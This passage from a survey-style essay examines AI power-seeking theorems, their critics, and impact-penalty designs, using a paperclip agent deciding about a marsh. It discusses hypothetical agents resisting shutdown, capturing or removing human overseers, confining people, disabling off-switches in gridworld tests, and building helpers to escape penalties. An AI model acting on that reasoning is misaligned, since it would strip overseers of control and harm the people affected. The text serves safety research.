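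An agent of this kind will trade with people only while trade brings it more resources than taking them would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that the far greater resources in space would not protect the Earth, because a machine that can mine asteroids will still strip the Earth unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

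But the agent in this model knows what every strategy will lead to, so it can never gain by leaving a region intact until it learns more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that real agents lack this knowledge, and that their result may have little bearing on what a particular limited agent will find. An uncertain agent may well have a reason to leave the marsh intact as a reserve, but it can do that best if nobody else has a say in what happens to the marsh.

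### The definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and its next state depends only on its present state and its action. Each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward. They define power as

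POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward an agent gets by following the best policy from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over a set of possible reward functions, each representing a goal. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state therefore has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

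Suppose the permit to drain the marsh expires this year, so the agent must clear it this year or not at all. If the agent clears it, the site will permanently be a factory. If not, the agent can choose next year among three permanent uses: a flood barrier, a water filter or a source of rust-proofing plants. Suppose also that we know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw the value of each end state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value. If the agent is patient enough for only the end states to matter, keeping the marsh is best with probability 3/4. The cleared site has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one draw. The intact marsh has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

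### The symmetry argument

The result does not depend on drawing the values evenly. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The factory gets the highest value in 6 of these, and one of the marsh's uses gets it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues call the set of such reassignments the orbit of a reward function. Their proof pairs the members of an orbit by swapping the factory's value with the flood barrier's. Whenever the factory is the best end state, the swap makes the flood barrier best, so at least half of every orbit favours the move that leads to more end states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this share to at least three-quarters for a toy environment in which one end state is a dead end. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward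 function in a million would make dying immediately Pac-Man's best option.

So far, this supports the argument for caution. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer options. The same could be true of a marsh.

But the count can just as easily favour taking control. Suppose the village will keep the site as a fishing ground if the agent leaves it alone. If the agent seizes the site, it can choose among a factory, a flood barrier and a source of plants. Seizing it is now best in three draws out of four. POWER measures only what the agent can reach, so the villagers' loss of options doesn't affect the result.

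Shutdown works in the same way. An agent that lets people switch it off remains in one state for ever. If it resists and can still reach three other states, resisting is best in three draws out of four. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

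### What the theorems assume

The result about end states applies to an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the two possible next states, the cleared site and the intact marsh, and each is better in half the draws. Short lookahead thus removes the tendencies to keep options open and to resist shutdown.

The theorems also require an agent that always knows what state it is in and follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks and trained systems don't meet these conditions, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They write that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also do not claim to understand formally when agents that seek POWER would disempower others, which is the step at issue between the fence and the families.

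More POWER does not always make a move better, either. In one of their examples, one route leads to three end states and a shorter one leads to two of them. The longer route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the shorter one is best in two draws out of three, because the longer one is a detour to the end states they share. Waiting may likewise be a detour for an agent that will probably clear the marsh anyway.

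An agent may also have options it doesn't know about. To allow for this, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows for each goal. Suppose the agent knows both possible uses of cleared land but only one of the marsh's three. The marsh then offers more power than cleared land by the original measure (3/4 against 2/3) but less by the revised one (1/2 against 2/3). This agent would clear the marsh to keep its options open.

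### Which goals an agent is likely to have

These results all count goals, so how well they predict what agents will do depends on which goals agents will actually have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that in a single choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would help it survive or gain resources.

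That leaves out the usual reason for acquiring resources, which is to be better placed for later choices. When Gallow considers a wider range of decisions, he does find three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the second bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

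The bias against chance can be small. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each lead to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. If we draw the values of the outcomes from a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. The other acts are each best less often because averaging two outcomes makes extreme values rarer.

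This bias can work against keeping options open. In a discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow wrote that more plans begin by keeping options open, because each later choice adds another plan, but that these plans also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger. Waiting to find out whether a marsh is useful likewise keeps options open but leaves more to chance.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to treating goals as random at all, since people will design these agents and try to give them good goals. In the universe of bits, for example, designers could give the human region a heavy weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Thorstad also compares the counting argument to a choice between helping an old lady, insulting her, mugging her and murdering her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among these acts favor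 another act over helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to mug her.

His best example shows that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If the network is large enough, entering it is best under most reward functions. In the small case above, splitting "switched off" into nine states would make accepting shutdown best in nine draws out of twelve. We can't infer much from the number of states if the agent would treat the nine as one, but if it would treat them as different, designers have an easy way to make it accept something very like shutdown.

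The same objection applies to the marsh. The figure of three in four comes from assuming that the values of the flood barrier, the filter and the plants are independent. If all three were always worth the same to the agent, keeping the marsh would be best in only half the draws.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but as Thorstad says, it needs a separate argument. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so.

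Tarsney thinks the critics have found a lack of support for the claim about power, not evidence against it. His version assumes less than the earlier theorems. The agent's goal can be any ranking of final outcomes, not just a sum of rewards over time, and the agent can face any finite sequence of choices and chance events. The goal is chosen at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any pattern of preferences. Under these assumptions, Tarsney finds that power, in several senses, is useful for most goals.

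Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. For example, if one move gives the agent a choice between two certain outcomes and another gives it a choice among four gambles, we may be unable to say which move gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants. But if a move would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, then, ignoring costs, no other move could serve any goal better. So Tarsney expects power to be a better guide to what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Counting goals may therefore predict little about what an agent will do with one wetland, but more about whether it would take control of everything.

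### From wanting power to taking it

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If someone wants a machine to fetch milk as soon as possible, acquiring advanced technology first would only delay the milk. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion.

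How strongly an agent wants power also matters. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a nation-state that seeks power may still spare its competitors, since it may put at least a modest value on their people's welfare.

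More power for the agent also doesn't always mean less for people. Gallow observes that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, we cannot tell what power looks like for an agent whose ends we don't know, or whether its power conflicts with ours. Thorstad reports another of Gallow's arguments, that disempowering humans might close off some of an agent's options because it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

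These criticisms matter most when nobody knows the agent's goal. They do much less to reassure the families by the wetland, because the paperclip agent's goal is known and gives them no weight. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat people well, and compares its attitude towards them to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The paperclip agent builds the fence if the benefits to its goal outweigh the drawbacks, and in the example they do.

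### Human override as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. He considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and thinks human oversight would not correct the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. If the goal takes time to achieve, the agent must allow for the chance that people will override it before then. If an override would make it lose the whole 123, a 10 per cent chance of one makes waiting worth 12.3 less.

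Clark calls this an incentive and not a prediction, because the incentive's strength is an open question and the agent may have no way to reduce the risk without giving up too much. If it has several ways, it will compare what it would give up with each. It might comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who could stop it, or remove them.

The less familiar part of his argument is about agents with good goals. An agent whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it could stop anyone from ever using the override and leave most people no worse off. Suppose ten people in a town of 10,000 can override it. Even if capturing them destroyed all their welfare, the town's total would fall by only 0.1 per cent. If capturing them also secured an extra 1 per cent of the agent's goal, the agent would gain overall. Clark calculates that at least 100 people would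 have to hold the override before the harm to them outweighed that gain.

The calculation assumes that each person's welfare counts equally and can be added up, and that the harm does not spread beyond the captured overseers. It also assumes that the most the agent could achieve equals the town's total welfare. Clark admits that he stipulated this without evidence. He considers it an open question how many real systems would treat their goals as settled in this way.

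The result changes if the agent expects oversight to be useful, and limited foresight can give it grounds for this. As before, waiting is worth 123 − 96e to an agent that will choose wrongly next year with probability e. Suppose its overseers would catch half of its mistakes, but have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly shutting the project down and leaving it with nothing. With them, waiting is worth

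0.95 × (123 − 48e)

If e is above about 12 per cent, the agent does better with its overseers than without them. It would then keep them even if removing them took no effort or resources. Its self-doubt would protect some of their options as well as its own, but only while it thinks their judgement is worth the interference.

### An agent that declines to build its successor

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans modelled a paperclip-making AI whose self-interest limits its own power. The AI could take everyone else's resources only if it became more powerful, and under some designs it can become more powerful only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. It then faces the same control problem that people face with AI, because the new AI may take the resources for its own purposes. If the first AI cannot prevent this, it does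 better not to create the second.

Suppose the agent's present resources are worth 100 to it. A successor would double them, but with probability q it would turn on the agent and leave it nothing. Building the successor has an expected value of 200 × (1 − q), so the agent declines if q is above one half. The agent is then being genuinely cautious, because it declines out of uncertainty about what an irreversible step will lead to.

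This caution gives people only narrow protection. An agent that solves the control problem will go ahead, and so will one that can improve itself directly without changing its goal. The existing agent could also still harm people with the abilities it has, and it may take control of their laboratories to stop them from building a rival.

### People kept as a possible resource

The older hope that machines would keep people for their possible uses has the same weakness as the wetland argument. Machines could keep people for later use and still restrict their freedom, as a farmer does with cattle.

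Suppose people's possible later uses are worth v to the agent on average. If it leaves them free, it loses 12.3 to the 10 per cent risk of interference described earlier. If it confines them, it avoids that risk but loses 3 and keeps only a share r of v. Removing them is worth 0. The agent's choice then depends on v and r.

| Later use of people (v) | Share kept in captivity (r) | Left free | Confined | Removed | Agent's choice |
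|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | −7.3 | 1 | 0 | confines them |
| 5 | 0.4 | −7.3 | −1 | 0 | removes them |
| 20 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 13 | 0 | confines them |
| 20 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 5 | 0 | leaves them free |

Leaving people free is the agent's better option only in the last row, where people are worth a lot to it and captivity would destroy most of that worth. Defenders of optionality rely on the second condition when they say that coercion narrows what people produce. They may be right about science and invention, which seem to need people who can follow their own ideas. But captivity would do much less damage to people's value as a reserve of labour or genes. A paperclip agent that wanted discoveries would mainly want them in metallurgy, so it might leave the metallurgists free and confine everyone else.

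## Build in caution by penalising the loss of options

The paperclip agent spares the marsh, or the families who fish there, only while it expects to gain from doing so. Its designers can give it another reason by penalising any action that changes what it could still achieve. The agent may then leave the marsh alone even if it has never thought of a way to use the marsh to make paperclips.

The case for this design rests on the designers' limited foresight rather than the agent's. Designers can't list everything the agent should leave alone, so the goal they write will omit some of it. Researchers call the resulting damage "side effects", meaning changes to the world that the goal neither requires nor forbids. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note that the environment is already fairly good by people's standards, so a random change is more likely to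 be very bad than very good.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treat goal-setting as a repeated process in which designers write a goal, watch what the agent does and correct the goal. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal needs. But such damage usually hampers many goals at once, as spilt paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down yet.

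In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) models this as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only after it has begun to act. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its expected performance over all the goals it might have. This resembles the wetland calculation, except that the agent is now unsure about its goal. The penalty does not double-count the value of waiting, because the paperclip agent's calculation covers only the marsh's uses for making paperclips.

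### Baseline, measure and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

payoff = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

At each step the agent receives its reward for the task minus a penalty for how far the world is from a baseline, the state against which the designers measure side effects. The designers have to choose the baseline, the deviation measure d and the penalty's weight β, which other papers call λ.

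Penalising the loss of options is more flexible than banning irreversible actions. A robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't put the eggs back together. With a penalty of the right size, it breaks the eggs because the omelette earns a large reward, but it walks round a vase in its way.

The simplest measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. This measure gives every irreversible act the same maximum charge, so once the robot has broken an egg, it pays nothing extra for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to correct this. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ to the power of the number of steps the agent needs to get there, averaged over chance events. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. The charge is the average loss of reachability over all states:

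d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose the wetland site can be a marsh, a pond, a rice field, a gravel yard or a factory. With γ at 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach. From the marsh, the agent can turn the site into any of the five. If it digs a pond and can't restore the marsh, d is 1/5. If it builds the factory and can never remove it, d is 4/5. The simpler measure would give a penalty of 1 in both cases.

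### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The agent pays for the difference between acting and doing nothing, written ∅:

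payoff = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division keeps the charge the same if the designers change the units in which they score the auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, dropped it and took a simple average over the n auxiliary goals:

payoff = task reward − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Suppose the paperclip agent has three auxiliary goals: keeping the machines running, collecting plant compounds and storing goods on dry ground. If it does nothing, it could score 5, 8 and 2 on them. If it clears the marsh, it could score 5, 1 and 4. The absolute changes are 0, 7 and 2, which average 3. If clearing earns a task reward of 10 and doing nothing earns 0, then with a penalty weight of λ, clearing is worth 10 − 3λ, and the agent stops clearing once λ exceeds 10/3.

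Under the 2019 formula, the penalty for the same action is 9/15 of λ, so λ would have to exceed about 16.7. A weight that works in one version can therefore be far too low in the other.

Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also counts the extra 2 the agent could achieve in dry storage. If it counted only losses, the average would be 7/3, and the agent would clear for any λ below about 4.3.

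An agent loses little by taking an action it can easily undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and k at 5, the limit is about 4.9, compared with a maximum possible value of 100.

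Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the agent could also build on a gravel pit, for a task reward of 6 and an average change of 1. When λ is above 6, the agent does nothing. Between 2 and 6 it builds on the pit, and below 2 it clears the marsh. Designers who lower λ gradually and stop as soon as the agent starts work get the factory without losing the marsh. But if there were no gravel pit, the agent would start by clearing the marsh.

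### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't afterwards put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for what it could still do next:

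extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Each task is to reach one particular state. Vᵢ(s) is γ to the power of the number of steps from s to that state, again averaged over chance events. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that.

But this reward gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. If someone is about to eat a plate of sushi, the agent takes the plate away, because eating the sushi would rule out any later task that involved it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from its default behaviour for some purpose other than its task.

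Suppose the families will turn the marsh into rice fields for good unless the agent stops them. From the intact marsh, the agent could later do a task that needs a marsh at once, and a task that needs rice fields one step later. With no other task to do, it stops the families if

F(marsh) > (1 − γ) × F(rice)

When γ is 0.99, the agent interferes if a later task is more than a hundredth as likely to need the marsh as it is to need the rice fields.

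To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, usually doing nothing. The agent imagines a second agent that has followed this policy from the start, and gets credit for a future task only when both have completed it. In the formula, Vᵢ becomes γ raised to the larger of the two agents' step counts. The second agent is left with rice fields and can never get the marsh back, so the first gains nothing by protecting the marsh from the families. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere whenever each action has only one possible outcome, and that the method then gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

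Chance makes this harder. If a visitor to a room knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let it fall in those cases but not break it in the other nine. To do that, it would have to know whether the vase would have fallen on this occasion if the agent had done nothing, and the researchers don't see how it could know that outside a simulation.

A robot can also consider later tasks simply to save itself work. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot moves blocks between coloured regions one task at a time. A planner that considers only the current task puts an unwanted block in the blue region, then has to move it again when the next task needs that space. The study's planner also estimates the expected work of later tasks, so the robot does slightly more work at first to put the block out of the way. This makes the robot's own later work easier, but does not protect anything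 its future tasks will not involve.

### How each baseline fails

A penalty measured from the starting state counts every change since the agent was switched on, including changes made by people or by nature, so the agent interferes to prevent them. In the wetland, it would keep the families from planting rice even if its own work had nothing to do with the marsh.

The designers could instead compare the world with what it would be like if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that this inaction baseline can make the agent undo its own work, a behaviour they call offsetting. In their example, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact, so the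 agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Likewise, an agent that earned a single reward for pumping flood water out of the village might then let the water back in.

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The penalty for saving the vase applies once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But this comparison can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it. To detect such effects, the agent has to simulate two futures, one in which it acts and then does nothing and one in which it does nothing from the start, and compare them.

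Even with these simulations, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm that it has set in motion. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under the original inaction baseline, the outcome is compared with one in which the agent never opened the door and the vase stayed whole, so the agent closes the door.

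In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline. By 2020, a largely unchanged team preferred the original inaction baseline because of cases like the door. They proposed to deal with offsetting by changing the task reward, so that the agent receives it for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. That seems reasonable, because designers are more likely to manage to describe what they want done than everything they want left alone.

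"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road will crash as soon as the agent stops steering, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify a suitable baseline for each kind of work.

### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these methods between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. An agent scored 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour.

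In two of the test worlds, a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while one with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the world with the vase on the belt, the unpenalised agent scored 0.98, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline and discounting scored 0. In a third world, the agent had to push a box aside and could do so without wedging it in a corner. The simple measure of getting back to the baseline scored 0 there with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

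Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran five tests with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, saving a vase and then breaking it, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. "Pass" in the next table means the best available outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
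| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, charge for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
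| Full attainable utility method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The full method had a perfect model of its world and simulated nine steps ahead. The version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared its options only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is still running, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. That goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing for one step, since it could still disable the switch on the next step. The agent is therefore penalised for a change of 1, when it should be penalised for a change of 250.

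Five random goals were enough in the crate test, which suggests that damage to one goal tends to come with damage to many others. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too, if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. They did not attribute their own method's success to measuring goals instead of states.

In the 2020 experiments on future tasks, the reward without a baseline policy made the agent take the sushi in every episode, and adding the baseline policy stopped this. A reward for being able to return to the start did not help when the task required an irreversible step. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins that vanish when collected, an agent with this reward wedged both boxes, as did an unpenalised agent, while the future-task agent wedged neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent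 using a neural network to approximate it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the unpenalised agent.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells in a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Their first agents earned high rewards but tended to cause large side effects.

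Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, and its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

Random goals were unworkable over billions of possible states, so the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. It spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different positions, then trained on the task as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

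| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | higher | 28% |
| Remove cells, easy levels | about equal | about 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

An agent penalised more crudely, for every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects in two of the three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted. In the task where cells appeared at random, that agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

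These results are encouraging but narrow. The experimenters tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the experimenters, and they could not fully explain it. When they raised the final λ well above its usual 0.1, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also can't prevent damage the agent does while it is still learning.

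Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field soon afterwards in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They judged the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found that important challenges remained.

### Learning what can be undone

To apply any of these penalties, the agent has to know which states it could still reach. This is easy on a small grid, but calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical for a real factory. Other researchers have tried to have agents learn from experience which of their actions they can undo. Much of this work concerns robots that must practise without a person to reset their surroundings after each attempt.

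Reversibility-aware exploration, a method from 2021, learns from the order of events whether an action can be undone. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, the agent collects pairs of states that occurred within a fixed number of steps of each other, and a classifier learns to predict whether the move from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. If the records contain 50 moves of a crate to the left and 48 to the right, the classifier can't predict the direction, so the move is probably reversible. If they contain 50 marshes that became building sites and no building site that became a marsh, it can predict the direction with confidence, and the agent treats draining a marsh as irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* uses a reversibility classifier to detect when a robot has got into a state it can't leave.

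*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists four weaknesses of the order-based method. For example, the method misses ways back that take longer than its fixed number of steps, and it uses a single threshold to decide which actions to allow, though different situations need different thresholds. The proposed replacement keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps. It also lets the agent roll back a bad move, and penalises an action only when its estimated value falls below a threshold. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how learning without resets depends on reversibility.

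A learned estimate reflects what has happened in the agent's experience, not everything the agent could do. If nobody has ever tried to restore a marsh, the agent can't tell from the records whether it could restore one. To learn that draining is permanent, it needs records of drained marshes. Without them, it has to drain some marshes itself or learn from a simulation.

### Penalties since 2025

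*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists two other common ways to restrain current language models: keeping the trained model's behaviour close to that of the model it started from, and stopping training early. The first uses the original model's behaviour as its baseline instead of a state of the world, so it protects the marsh only if the original model would have left marshes alone. Both techniques also limit how much value the system can produce.

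*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command or making a call before its precondition holds. Designers shouldn't penalise a lack of progress, since the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to do nothing. Even with well-chosen penalties, training failed to produce agents that were reliably both well-behaved and successful unless the designers also rewarded compliance and showed the agent a few examples. In the factory, the designers might penalise the agent for opening a sluice without a permit. But this brings back the original difficulty, because they have to know in advance which actions are harmful.

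The closest recent descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They object that the original requires the agent to work out the best way to pursue every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, any system that scores actions can replace an auxiliary goal, for example a smaller language model that rates them for safety. The weight changes after every action:

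new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α if a large enough λ makes the agent choose a safe default. In their experiments on coding tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

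Suppose the agent's three auxiliary scores again change by 9 in total when it clears a marsh. This version penalises the plain sum of those changes, so the agent clears a marsh whenever λ is below 10/9. Let λ start at 1, η be 0.5 and α be 5 per cent, and let the agent meet a new marsh at every decision. It clears the first one, and λ rises to 1.475. Each harmless decision then lowers λ by 0.025, so the agent clears again after fifteen of them. From then on it clears every twentieth marsh, which is the 5 per cent rate the designers allowed.

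That may be what they want for a small, frequent harm. But if there is only one marsh, the agent will have destroyed it before the rule makes its first correction. The rule also works only if somebody notices the harm promptly, which is unlikely if people would have discovered the marsh's use only years later.

### Charging for gains as well as losses

Penalising only the loss of options would not stop the agent from taking control of the site. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on his method, Turner distinguished actions that restrict what an agent can attain from actions that enlarge it, such as gathering resources. The post therefore supports penalising both. Since the power theorems measure power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals, this in effect also penalises gaining power.

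Suppose that fencing off the marsh and keeping the families out would raise what the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals from 5, 8 and 2 to 6, 10 and 3. The average change is 4/3. If the fence adds 3 to the task reward, the agent builds it only if λ is below 2.25. If only losses were penalised, the fence would incur no penalty, and the agent would build it however high λ was.

The off-switch test shows the same difference. An agent that stays on can achieve more than one that people have switched off, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in options. Using the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch if they were penalised only for lost options, but generally left it alone if they were penalised for any change. They warn that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

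A capable agent could still find a plan valuable enough to outweigh the penalty, so the designers would have to raise the weight λ. If a new process makes clearing the marsh worth 30 instead of 10, λ has to exceed 10 to prevent it, and a weight of 4, which used to protect the marsh, is no longer enough.

The agent could also build a helper that is not subject to the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on low-impact AI, examined this possibility in a series of posts in 2020. The helper does the work and also restricts the original agent, so that the agent's scores on the auxiliary goals stay at 5, 8 and 2 whatever happens to the marsh. Armstrong points out in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that a powerful helper has many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards steady, which keeps the penalty very low. The agent may be penalised once for building the helper,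 but that penalty may be small compared with what it gains from draining the whole valley.

Turner suggested penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. A helper that makes more paperclips for the agent raises that ability, so the agent could not easily hide the gain. But depending on the penalty's weight, the agent might do nothing or pursue its goal as before. The penalty would also do little to protect a vase or a marsh, since destroying them may barely affect the agent's ability to make paperclips. In his thesis, Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

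Even without a helper, the agent can harm people and incur no penalty, because all the auxiliary goals measure what the agent itself could do. If evicting the families leaves its scores at 5, 8 and 2, the penalty is zero, however heavily it is weighted.

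## Build in caution by counting other people's options

Designers can protect the families by the marsh more directly by making other people's options part of the agent's objective. They don't have to know what those people want, because a family that can still fish, plant rice or let the reeds grow is more likely to get whatever it turns out to want than a family with no choice.

### Empowerment

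In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future, which they called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between what the agent does and what it later senses. Engineers use channel capacity for the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the action A is the signal, and the later state S is what arrives at the other end:

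empowerment = max I(A; S)

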